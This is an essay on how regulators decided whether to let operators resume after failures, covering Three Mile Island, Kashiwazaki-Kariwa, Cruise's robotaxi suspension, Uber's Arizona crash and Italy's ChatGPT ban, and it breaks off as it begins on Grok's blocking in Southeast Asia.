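On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island suffered the worst accident at a US commercial reactor. The neighbouring Unit 1, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says had the same designer, was shut down for refuelling. The NRC, which licenses American reactors, ordered the owner, Metropolitan Edison, to keep Unit 1 shut down. The agency said it lacked "reasonable assurance" that the reactor could run without endangering the public.

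No percentage defines reasonable assurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), which allowed the restart, followed more than 155 days of hearings with thirteen parties. The operator had to satisfy the agency about its own equipment, competence and integrity.

The equipment was the easiest part to check. The operator had to correct deficiencies in the plant, show that the clean-up of Unit 2 would not interfere with Unit 1, and show that certain electrical equipment could withstand radiation. It also had to repair steam generator tubes that had corroded in 1981, while the reactor was idle, after a chemical contaminated the cooling water. The corrosion was unrelated to the accident.

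Competence meant having enough staff and money, and an organisation able to run Unit 1 while cleaning up Unit 2. The training department, for example, grew from seven people to 55.

Integrity was harder to define. The NRC defined it as candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow its rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. It considered only conduct with a rational connection to running a plant safely, and it aimed to judge the whole pattern of that conduct, including anything the company had done to correct its failings.

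Before the accident, staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests on the cooling system. Metropolitan Edison later pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and no contest to six others. In 1981 the NRC learned that operators had cheated in their licensing examinations, and in some instances the company was slow to admit it. Richard Parks, an engineer on the clean-up, complained that his employer was breaking safety procedures, and the Department of Labor upheld his claim that he had suffered discrimination for complaining. In 1984 the NRC's staff said that if they had known during the original hearings how the company had behaved, they would probably have concluded that it failed the standard.

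In May 1985, four of the five commissioners nevertheless voted for a restart, reasoning that the managers responsible had gone. GPU Nuclear, part of the same corporate group, had replaced Metropolitan Edison as operator in 1982. Eight of its twelve senior staff had joined the group since the accident, and three of the other four had never been involved with Metropolitan Edison. The NRC also required nearly everyone who had operated Unit 2 before the accident to get its approval for any responsible post at Unit 1.

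James Asselstine, the dissenting commissioner, thought his colleagues had examined each scandal separately and dealt with it by moving a few people. He thought they never asked why the company kept breaking rules, and that the company had improved its training largely because further failures would have delayed the restart. The timing supports him, because the cheating and the treatment of Parks both came after the accident, when the company had strong reason to behave well.

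He also objected to the gaps in the evidence. Federal prosecutors had cleared GPU Nuclear's upper management of involvement in the falsified tests, but the commissioners had not seen the grand jury's evidence and did not know exactly who had taken part. Anyone who wanted a new hearing had to show that new information raised a significant safety concern and might have changed the original decision, and the NRC held that none of the information met that standard. The operator had to prove its fitness, but its opponents had to meet this standard to get much of the evidence against it heard.

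Frederick Bernthal voted for the restart, although he too had wanted more hearings. He pointed out that the same management ran another reactor at Oyster Creek, and that no commissioner had ever seriously tried to shut it down. His comparison is a fair test of whether a regulator means what it says about integrity. If a regulator finds a developer too dishonest to return one repaired AI system to use, it should have a good reason for letting the developer's other systems keep running.

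NRC staff had proposed limiting the reactor to 25% power at first and inspecting it around the clock. The commissioners had found the operator trustworthy, so they declined to impose either condition on grounds of integrity. But because the reactor had been idle for more than six years, they required the operator to raise power in stages and ordered extra inspections. Asselstine wanted inspectors on site day and night for at least a year and six months at 25% power. He said that inspectors can check only a small part of what an operator does and must trust it for the rest. Marjorie and Norman Aamodt, who took part in the hearings, objected that no amount of policing could replace a trustworthy operator. Inspectors can still catch some faults early, but a regulator that doubts a company's honesty should be cautious about any condition that depends on the company's own records.

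### When the fear itself does harm

People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), an association of residents around Harrisburg, said a restart would injure them even without another accident. Its members described anxiety, a sense of helplessness, and physical complaints such as rashes and aggravated ulcers. They said a working reactor would constantly remind them of the accident and the chance of another. They also expected teachers, doctors and businesses to avoid the area. The NRC decided not to take evidence on these claims.

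PANE relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their major actions. It argued that agencies must consider psychological harm because they must consider effects on health, and psychological harm is one. A federal appeals court agreed, holding that psychological health deserves the same recognition as other aspects of health, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *People Against Nuclear Energy v. NRC* (1982).

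The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). Justice Rehnquist accepted that health can include psychological health, but held that the Act covers an effect only if it has a reasonably close causal connection to a change in the physical environment. He compared this to the rule in injury claims that defendants are not liable for every remote consequence of their conduct.

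The NRC had considered the low-level radiation, warm water and fog that a restart would release, as well as the risk of an accident and its possible effects. PANE argued that residents' perception of that risk would distress them and make them ill. Rehnquist reasoned that a risk is by definition "unrealized in the physical world", and that having a risk as a link between the restart and the illness made the causal chain too long for the Act to cover. Otherwise, he suggested, agencies might have to study the worries of residents' relatives in other parts of the country.

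This reasoning moves too quickly from the accident to the fear of it. The accident hasn't happened, but the fear may already be making people ill. Someone whose ulcer gets worse when the reactor restarts is ill whether or not the reactor ever fails. The length of the causal chain doesn't settle the matter either, since warm water that might kill fish and cost fishermen their living also does so in several steps. PANE's chain is different because one of its steps takes place in people's minds.

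A better reason to be wary of that step is that if agencies gave full weight to any fear, a false rumour could block a safe project. The Court observed that PANE's members seemed to think another accident much more likely than the NRC did. But an agency could deal with unfounded fears by asking how severe the distress is and how reasonable its cause is. PANE's members had lived through an accident serious enough for the state governor to recommend evacuating pregnant women and small children.

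In a law article on the case, Dougherty (1983) argued that the Act's history gives health the highest priority. He found no serious fault with the result, but he thought the opinion left some questions unresolved.

The Supreme Court interpreted one statute and did not deny that fear can injure people. Rehnquist acknowledged that whether a technology's gains are worth its risks "may be an important public policy issue". But no later stage of the restart decision required anyone to consider that question. The appeals court had already held that the Atomic Energy Act did not require the NRC to address PANE's claims, and nobody challenged that part of its ruling.

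The 1982 referendums had no more effect. Majorities in Dauphin, Cumberland and Lebanon counties voted against a restart, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that it was not a legislature and had to apply the safety laws. It also said economics had played no part in its decision. But when opponents asked it to delay the restart, it refused partly because of the cost to others, citing the operator's estimate that each month of delay would cost electricity customers $6.7 million. Weighing such costs is a normal part of deciding whether to delay an order, so the NRC was not breaking its own rule. Still, it considered customers' bills in refusing the delay, and it never took evidence on the neighbours' distress.

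Fear of the night telephone line could also do harm, because some callers who read about the woman with sepsis might stop using the line and stay at home with serious symptoms. The board should find out how often that happens and include it in the interests judgement.

### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa: a safety review and a ban

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. About 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*). Investigators blamed TEPCO's poor safety culture and criticised its collusion with the safety authorities, according to LBC's *World's largest nuclear reactor restarts for first time since Fukushima disaster*.

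TEPCO also runs Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a seven-reactor plant in Niigata Prefecture, on the opposite coast. The 2011 disaster did not damage it, but all seven reactors were off by 2012 as part of a national shutdown. Local people were already distrustful because an earthquake had partly damaged the plant in 2007.

After Fukushima, Japan created a new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, and gave it stricter standards. The regulator gave permission for Units 6 and 7 to restart in December 2017, World Nuclear News (2025) reports. But it then banned TEPCO from operating the plant because of serious security failings found in 2021, and did not clear the company until 2023. TEPCO's fitness to run the plant was therefore still open to review after the units had passed the safety tests. A board could similarly withdraw permission from an AI developer whose repaired system works well but whose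 staff leave it open to tampering.

### Niigata gives its consent

In Japan, a utility is also expected to get local approval before it restarts a reactor. National law gives prefectural governors no formal veto, and the practice rests on custom and on safety agreements between utilities and local governments. It still has political force. In 2016 Niigata elected Ryuichi Yoneyama governor after he promised not to approve a restart, and DW reported that he received 528,455 votes.

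The national government asked for Niigata's agreement in March 2024, by which time Hideyo Hanazumi was governor. CNIC (2025), an anti-nuclear group, reports that he based his decision on meetings with the mayors of all 30 municipalities, public hearings and a survey of residents. He consented on 21 November 2025, on condition that the national government commit to seven requests.

The industry association JAIF lists those requests. Hanazumi wanted clearer explanations for residents, faster work on evacuation routes and shelters that could cope with heavy snow, and a prompt reassessment of safety if new scientific findings emerged. He also asked the government to monitor TEPCO more effectively, because the public still did not trust the company. These requests were useful, but most concerned future work, and the reactor could start before anyone had built the shelters.

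Hanazumi asked the prefectural assembly for a vote of confidence and had indicated that he would resign if he lost. The assembly backed him on 22 December. Argus Media's *Japan's Niigata assembly backs Tepco's nuclear return* (2025) reports that the motion was attached to a supplementary budget request of 31 million yen. A member who wanted to keep the governor but reject the restart had no obvious way to do both. A separate vote on the restart would have shown consent more clearly.

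TEPCO planned to restart Unit 6 on 20 January 2026 but delayed the restart by a day because of a faulty alarm (Mediafax, *Japonia repornește cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume*). It soon stopped the reactor because of equipment problems and announced a second start in February (News On Japan, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant Restarted*). Commercial operation began on 16 April, about 50 days late, after two postponements for technical reasons (Jiji Press, *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*). A gradual start is supposed to reveal such faults, so the stoppages are weak evidence for or against TEPCO.

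In June 2026 Yamaguchi reported that the plant was operating again. But Unit 6's cooling pool for used fuel was 88% full, and Japan still had no viable plan for permanent disposal. Hanazumi had asked the national government to take responsibility for the used fuel too.

### What residents thought

In a prefectural survey, 50% of residents were positive about a restart and 47% were negative (Adnkronos, *Niigata Governor Tolerates Restart of TEPCO N-Power Plant*, 2025). When the prefecture asked people within 30 kilometres of the plant whether the conditions for a restart had been met, 61% said no and 39% said yes (The Japan Times, 2025). Another survey result, published in October, showed that nearly 70% of residents worried about TEPCO running the plant (DW).

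Opposition was lower in the two places that host the plant, at 33% in Kariwa village and 40% in Kashiwazaki city, according to Adnkronos' *Many Locals Oppose Kashiwazaki-Kariwa N-Plant Restart* (2025). In Tokamachi and Tsubame, opponents outnumbered supporters. Kariwa was the only place where a majority thought the conditions had been met.

Money may be part of the explanation, since people near the plant expected jobs and other economic benefits. In August 2025 the government said it would extend financial help for communities near nuclear plants from a radius of 10 kilometres to 30, hoping to win support for restarts. TEPCO announced about 100 billion yen for new businesses and jobs in Niigata. Such payments can fairly compensate people who accept a risk on behalf of others, but they can also make it hard for a poor community to refuse, and they don't make the reactor safer.

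The prefecture also found that residents who understood the safety and emergency measures better were more likely to support the restart. Explanations may reassure people, but supporters may also pay more attention to explanations, so the finding does not prove that better publicity would persuade the other residents.

### For and against local consent

The best argument for asking local people is that they would suffer most from an accident. Newsbeast's *Η Ιαπωνία επαναλειτουργεί τον μεγαλύτερο πυρηνικό σταθμό του κόσμου* notes that most of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's electricity goes to the Tokyo area, about 220 kilometres away. The national government wants more nuclear power and has strong reason to consider the interests of the people who will use it. A separate local decision gives those at risk some bargaining power, which Hanazumi used to ask for roads, shelters and closer supervision of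 TEPCO. Pennsylvania opposed a restart until someone guaranteed the money to clean up Unit 2, but the NRC did not need the state's agreement.

The decision on local consent also doesn't change the safety finding. Niigata could refuse because its people distrusted TEPCO, without claiming to know more than the regulator about reactors. Governor Hanazumi did not make full use of this freedom. He said he could not stop the restart on the basis of "vague anxieties" or reasons that lacked a rational basis. That would be a good answer from someone repeating the safety review, but a governor whom the government has asked for consent may reasonably consider whether residents can live comfortably beside a plant run by a company they distrust.

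One argument against local consent is that a restart affects people far beyond the prefecture. The national government expected it to strengthen the power supply in eastern Japan, restrain prices and provide low-carbon electricity. A small area that could refuse for any reason might make everyone else much worse off. Majority consent also means little to someone living next to the plant who voted against the restart. And a local government may know less than the regulator about the danger, or care more about a subsidy.

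These objections are good reasons not to let a local body overrule a finding that a plant is unsafe, and perhaps to let the national government override a local refusal if it gives public reasons. They are weaker reasons to exclude local people from the decision. Niigata's consent had no clear legal force, yet the national government spent about twenty months seeking it and made promises to get it.

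Whether local people consent can depend largely on who counts as local. Kariwa village thought the conditions had been met, most people within 30 kilometres disagreed, and the prefecture as a whole was almost evenly divided on the restart itself. The strongest case is for asking residents of the 30-kilometre zone, because planners drew it around the area that might need urgent protection. But those residents had no vote of their own, and the governor and assembly of the whole prefecture made the decision. The hospital group would face a similar choice if it asked patients about the night telephone line. A vote of everyone in its area would mostly reflect the views of healthy people who want quick answers, so it should ask patients with complicated histories separately.

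The people driven from their homes by the Fukushima disaster had no formal say in Niigata's decision. At Three Mile Island, the neighbours who had lived through the accident were also those at risk from a restart, but in Japan the two groups lived in different prefectures. Fukushima's evacuees could give valuable evidence about how TEPCO behaves before and after a disaster, which bears on its fitness to run another plant. They may also benefit from the restart, because TEPCO still has to compensate them and clean up the ruined plant. The clean-up is estimated to cost 22 trillion yen, and Newsbeast reports a company estimate that running one reactor could improve TEPCO's profits by about 100 billion yen. Niigata's residents therefore bear the risk of a restart that may help TEPCO pay what it owes to the people it harmed in Fukushima.

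## Cruise in California: a driverless fleet suspended after dragging a pedestrian

People crossing a city street have even less say over driverless cars than Niigata's residents had over a reactor. On 2 October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a human driver. Cruise soon announced a software repair. But it had not told the DMV about the dragging, so the DMV also had to decide whether to believe what Cruise said about the repair.

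### The crash and the repair

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with the state's utilities regulator. At about 9:30 p.m., a woman stepped into a crossing against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over at about 7 miles per hour, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

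After a collision, a Cruise car could either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic. Pulling over makes sense after a minor collision, but not when someone is under the car. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Exponent, an engineering firm hired to find the cause, identified three errors. The software failed to detect where the woman was, and it incorrectly determined both which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. It classified the crash as a side collision, so the car pulled over.

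The software had correctly detected and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent thought a human driver would have done better than the robotaxi. That is plausible, because a driver who sees a person disappear in front of the car has good reason to stop and look underneath.

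On 2 November Cruise recalled the driving software in 950 cars. It said that an update would have kept the car still after the October crash, and promised to install it before any of the cars drove without a human again. In its order, the DMV had more broadly questioned whether the cars could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. An update that keeps a car still after a crash like the one in October might not stop it from moving with a child or a cyclist beneath it.

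Safe driving after the update would not have proved much either, since Cruise described the crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such a crash happens about once in five million miles, an unrepaired fleet would have a 37% chance of driving the next five million without one. Better evidence would come from staged tests and simulations, and the DMV would depend on Cruise to report the results honestly.

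### What Cruise left out

By the next morning Cruise had told more than 100 of its employees that the car had dragged the woman. That day it briefed the mayor's office, the DMV and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and answer questions. Its internet connection was poor, and the officials probably did not see the ending clearly. They did not ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it.

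In the afternoon Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, this time without technical trouble. One official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise said yes and replayed the video several times. The DMV later said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They were entitled to correct those reports, but the Nissan driver's fault had no bearing on whether a Cruise car would drag another person. Cruise also kept showing reporters a clip that ended before its own car hit the woman, and it left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

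### Suspended until the DMV is satisfied

On 24 October the DMV suspended two permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for each suspension, one based on safety and one on Cruise's conduct. For the public service, the DMV relied on rules covering cars that are unsafe for public use and manufacturers that misrepresent safety information. For testing, it concluded that public safety required an immediate suspension and that Cruise's acts or omissions had made its testing an unreasonable risk. The DMV reasoned that Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging had hindered the department from judging the cars' safety.

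The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* required Cruise to stop driverless testing until the DMV "has verified that the manufacturer has taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies". The rule for Cruise's public service, in the code's *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*, was almost the same. Neither states a standard of proof. The DMV said only that Cruise must meet its requirements "to the department's satisfaction", and it set no end date for the suspension.

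In practice, the burden was on Cruise, and the cars would stay off the road if it did nothing. The California Code of Regulations' *Administrative Procedures for a Suspension or Revocation of Permit* allowed Cruise to request a hearing within five days, at which it would have to show why the suspension should not continue. The DMV's director, or an official the director chose, would decide, so the department that had accused Cruise of misrepresentation would also judge its response.

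The lack of a standard of proof is a weakness because the DMV could have accepted a plausible explanation from one company and demanded near certainty from another. Outsiders would also have struggled to tell whether it had been too lenient or too strict.

The DMV stated its requirements more clearly. It asked for the cause of the crash, the changes Cruise had made and tested, revised safety procedures for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, updated training, and an analysis of whether the car's movement after its first stop was an unreasonable risk. Cruise also had to explain why it had not shared complete, unedited data at first, and what it had changed so that it would in future. It had to hand over everything it had given NHTSA as well, which would let the DMV compare the two accounts.

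None of these requests concerned what a return would do for riders or the city. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, raised the industry's interests when he telephoned the DMV's director on the morning of the suspension. He asked whether suspending a permit over an accident that a human had started was what they wanted "to do for the industry". Under the reinstatement rules, the DMV had no reason to consider the effect on the industry, just as the FAA has no reason to consider airlines' demand for an aircraft when deciding whether it is unsafe.

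### Whether Cruise could be believed

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with city officials the same day, which is the best argument that it was not planning to hide the dragging from the DMV. But employees could still have noticed that the DMV had missed the dragging and decided not to point it out. Quinn Emanuel found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had missed it, and Cruise did not send the DMV the full video for ten days.

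The law firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm described Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing on GM's. Outsiders had little other evidence, and Koopman (2024) based his own published analysis of the crash and its aftermath on the material Cruise had commissioned, including a redacted version of Exponent's findings.

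For the recurrence finding, how often Cruise would leave out bad news, whatever the reason, matters more than whether it meant to mislead anyone, though intent matters a great deal for blame. Suppose the DMV is 80% sure that a repair works, and that a test would expose a remaining fault nine times in ten. If the company reports every result, a clean report reduces the chance that the fault remains from 20% to about 2%. If it leaves out half of its bad results, a clean report reduces that chance only to about 12%.

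Candour is therefore a reasonable condition for return even if the regulator does not want to punish anyone. Whether a lack of candour was deliberate still matters a little, because better procedures can correct carelessness but may not stop people who want to deceive.

Like the owners of Three Mile Island, Cruise replaced its managers. Vogt resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). New managers may be more honest, but a regulator can also depend on them less. The board deciding about the night telephone line could take recordings straight from the telephone system and choose which calls to examine, rather than let the developer select them.

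### Fines, supervised driving and closure

Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country within days of the suspension. It then also paused driving with safety drivers, although the DMV had left its permit for that in place. During 2024 it put cars back on the road with staff at the wheel, first in Arizona and later in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Cruise also settled with the authorities. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, had accused it of withholding information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 in January 2024 and eventually paid $112,500. In September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over incomplete crash reports and to accept extra reporting requirements. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

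That last admission weakens Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. Cruise had sent the false report to NHTSA, the same agency to which it had promptly given the video, which was supposed to show its good faith. The fines dealt with past conduct and gave the DMV little reason to trust the next set of test results. The extra reporting was more useful because it would let NHTSA check whether Cruise's reports had improved.

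In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. Cruise had not regained its driverless permits in California by then, so the DMV never had to say how much evidence would have been enough to reinstate them.

### Uber's return in another state

Uber had resumed testing much faster after a death. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona suspended Uber's testing there, but nine months later Uber began testing again in Pittsburgh, with Pennsylvania's permission. It put two employees in each car and drove only at low speeds, in daylight and in dry weather.

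Limits like these make an early return easier to defend, but a human aboard is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The car that killed Herzberg also had a safety driver, and she was not watching the road. A second employee reduces that danger unless both come to rely on the car. Uber also returned eleven months before federal investigators finished their work on the crash, in November 2019.

Uber had to satisfy only Pennsylvania, where the crash had not happened. It could therefore restart without resolving Arizona's objections, and pedestrians in Pittsburgh were exposed to a risk that Arizona's government had just refused to accept. The same could happen if a developer withdrew an AI system in one country and restarted it in another with weaker rules. The second country's regulator should at least obtain the first one's evidence and explain why it reached a different decision.

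### Bystanders without a role

The woman in San Francisco had not ordered a ride. Her later private settlement with Cruise gave her compensation but no part in deciding whether the cars returned. The rules allowed only the manufacturer to request a hearing and limited it to the listed grounds for suspension.

Pedestrians can avoid driverless cars only by staying off the streets where they drive, whereas a passenger who distrusts the cars can take a bus. People outside the cars also bear some of the danger without getting the convenience that riders do. A utilities commission analyst spoke to Cruise on 3 October and, according to the Cruise employee who took part, asked mostly about passenger safety and whether anyone had been inside the car. The car had been empty, and although these questions suited an agency that regulates paid rides, they did not address the harm to the pedestrian under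 it.

Only agencies represented future riders and road users. The DMV was responsible for protecting the public, and it did act. The city officials who noticed the second movement on the video knew the streets and would have had to deal with any later crash, but they had no vote on reinstatement.

There are good reasons not to give an injured pedestrian a veto over the fleet's return. She may know little about the repair, and she cannot speak for everyone who might be hurt later. But she could reasonably expect an explanation of what went wrong and a chance to say whether the company's account matches what happened to her. City agencies could give evidence on behalf of other road users, and the DMV could answer them in writing.

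### California's revised rules

California approved new rules for driverless cars on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV can now restrict a company without suspending it, for example by cutting the size of its fleet, limiting where or when it drives, or requiring a human aboard. San Francisco's transport, police and fire agencies had welcomed this power in a joint comment on the draft (SFMTA, 2025). The power also makes it easier to return a fleet to service gradually. A company whose cars have a fault that appears mainly after dark could run them by day while it tested a repair.

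A company must now submit a safety case before carrying the public. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The DMV may consult outside experts on the case. Most companies must also complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing. If a crash like Cruise's happens once in five million miles, a company would have about a 1% chance of having one in 50,000 miles, so the DMV has to rely mainly on the safety case to assess rare dangers.

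The new wording also reflects the problems that the Cruise case exposed. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes "exacerbating injury" among the risks that can justify refusing or suspending a permit, and the Cruise car did this to a woman the Nissan had already hurt. A company can lose its permit for misleading the DMV in any submission or failing to answer its questions, and after a collision the DMV can demand video and sensor data. A credible report from a member of the public can also prompt an inquiry, so an injured pedestrian could help start one, though she still has no formal role in deciding its outcome.

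To get a suspended permit back, a company must describe how it has dealt with the problems. Once the DMV is satisfied that they have been addressed, it "shall lift" the suspension. So the DMV has little room to keep a repaired fleet off the road because a city still objects, or for the sake of public confidence, as a medical tribunal might do with a doctor. The rules still do not specify how sure the DMV must be.

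They also do not govern voluntary pauses. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, stopped its driverless cars after a minor collision in Las Vegas, updated the software and started them again. No regulator had suspended the service, so Zoox decided for itself when the repair was good enough.

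## ChatGPT in Italy and Grok in 2026: services restored on conditions, and what AI law says

By contrast, regulators stopped two AI chatbots, ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 and Grok in three Southeast Asian countries in January 2026. In Italy, Malaysia and Indonesia, the service returned within about a month, and each time the regulator relied mainly on the company's own account of what it had changed.

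### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug could also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of payment cards. Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users.

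The order rested on four alleged breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out:

- OpenAI had not told users, or other people whose data it collected, what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models.
- Some of the information ChatGPT produced about people was false.
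- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms excluded children under 13.

The bug was not among them, and the inquiry had widened from one leak to whether the whole service was lawful. The Garante later estimated that the bug might have affected 440 Italian users, and gave OpenAI credit for fixing it quickly.

OpenAI offered to cooperate, met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the ban. The Garante replied with nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The ban would lapse as soon as OpenAI met the first seven, and the other two had later deadlines. The table compares the conditions with what OpenAI reported doing, as described in the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

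| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data for training, and what their rights are | 30 April | It published a privacy policy covering training |
| 2. Let users and non-users object to its use of data about them from other sources | 30 April | It offered an online form and an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false information about them, or have it erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | It took requests by form or email and was still researching correction |
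| 4. Show the privacy notice before registration, and to existing users when they first come back | 30 April | It added links to the home, log-in and registration pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | It chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own data | 30 April | It offered an opt-out form |
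| 7. Add an age gate that excludes minors by their stated age | 30 April | It turned away new users who gave an age under 13, and asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm a parent's consent |
| 8. Plan and introduce real age checks | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | It listed options in May and chose an outside firm, Yoti, in September |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | It arranged a newspaper interview and two newspaper notices without that agreement |

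On 28 April OpenAI wrote to the Garante reporting what it had done, and ChatGPT came back the same day. ANSA (2023) reported that the Garante described the changes as improvements. The Garante did not have to make a new decision, because its April order suspended the ban from the moment OpenAI complied. OpenAI therefore first judged for itself whether it had complied, and the Garante could step in again if it disagreed.

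It had some grounds to disagree. OpenAI had no working method for correcting false statements and let people ask for erasure instead. The third condition allowed this only if correction was technically impossible, and OpenAI said it was still looking into the matter. The seventh condition required an age check that kept out minors, but a 14-year-old could get in by ticking a box to say a parent had consented.

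### Lawful, but no safer

None of the nine conditions required OpenAI to show that private data would not leak again, or to measure how often ChatGPT produced false statements about real people before or after the changes. The conditions concerned legal compliance, and a service can meet them all and still repeat the harm. Similarly, a hospital group could publish a perfect privacy notice for its night telephone line while the system continued to miss sepsis.

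This was a reasonable way for a data-protection authority to proceed. Taking people's data without telling them is wrong even if it causes no further injury, and the notices and forms put part of that right. Compliance of this kind is also easy to verify. Anyone could check OpenAI's website for the privacy policy, so a letter confirming it was there needed little further proof. It would take much more proof to show that a model has stopped inventing facts.

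The Garante also considered people who did not use the service, which California's rules for driverless cars hardly did. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, but the Garante thought that OpenAI might have collected data about almost anyone in the country with public information online. It gave those people rights to object and to seek correction or erasure, but they had to find and submit the form themselves. Someone whom ChatGPT had wrongly described as a criminal could ask OpenAI to erase the statement, but had no assurance that the next version of the model would not repeat it.

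The complaint about accuracy was still unresolved eighteen months later. When the Garante closed its inquiry in November 2024, it passed that part of the case to the Irish data-protection authority, which had by then become OpenAI's main regulator in the EU.

### The condition OpenAI did not meet

Problems with the ninth condition arose within weeks of ChatGPT's return. OpenAI told the Garante on 15 May that it had carried out the campaign, mainly through an interview with its chief technology officer in *La Repubblica* and notices in that paper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it beforehand. OpenAI then proposed television and radio messages, but in June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and were unlikely to reach the right audience.

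Most of that public had never used ChatGPT and had no reason to visit OpenAI's website. The campaign made the other conditions useful to them, since people cannot object to something they have not heard of. Yet it was one of the two conditions that OpenAI could meet after the service returned.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in its November 2024 decision. Of this, €9 million was for the lack of transparency, the failure to establish a legal basis for training and the missing age checks, and €320,000 was for OpenAI's failure to notify the Garante of the data leak. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for the campaign. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and said it would appeal.

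A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. It decided the case on which country's authority was competent, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's note *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before then, but the court held that the Garante should have handed over the whole case. The firm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations.

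Nearly three years after ChatGPT's return, the penalty for the broken condition disappeared for an unrelated reason. The Garante had reserved the power to act again, but cutting off well over a million users because of a poor publicity campaign would have been hard to justify. It had a much stronger bargaining position in April 2023. It could have required the campaign before ChatGPT returned, or suspended the ban only until 15 May and extended the suspension once the campaign was under way. With a time-limited suspension, the ban would have resumed by default, and OpenAI would have had to show why the service should stay on.

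### Grok: three countries block it

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that people can use on the social network X. Elon Musk owns both companies. At the start of January 2026, people were using Grok to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children.

Indonesia cut off access to Grok on 10 January. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, according to VOI's *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. Malaysia followed on 11 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, reports that the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated Grok's "undressing" of people in photographs as a cybercrime.

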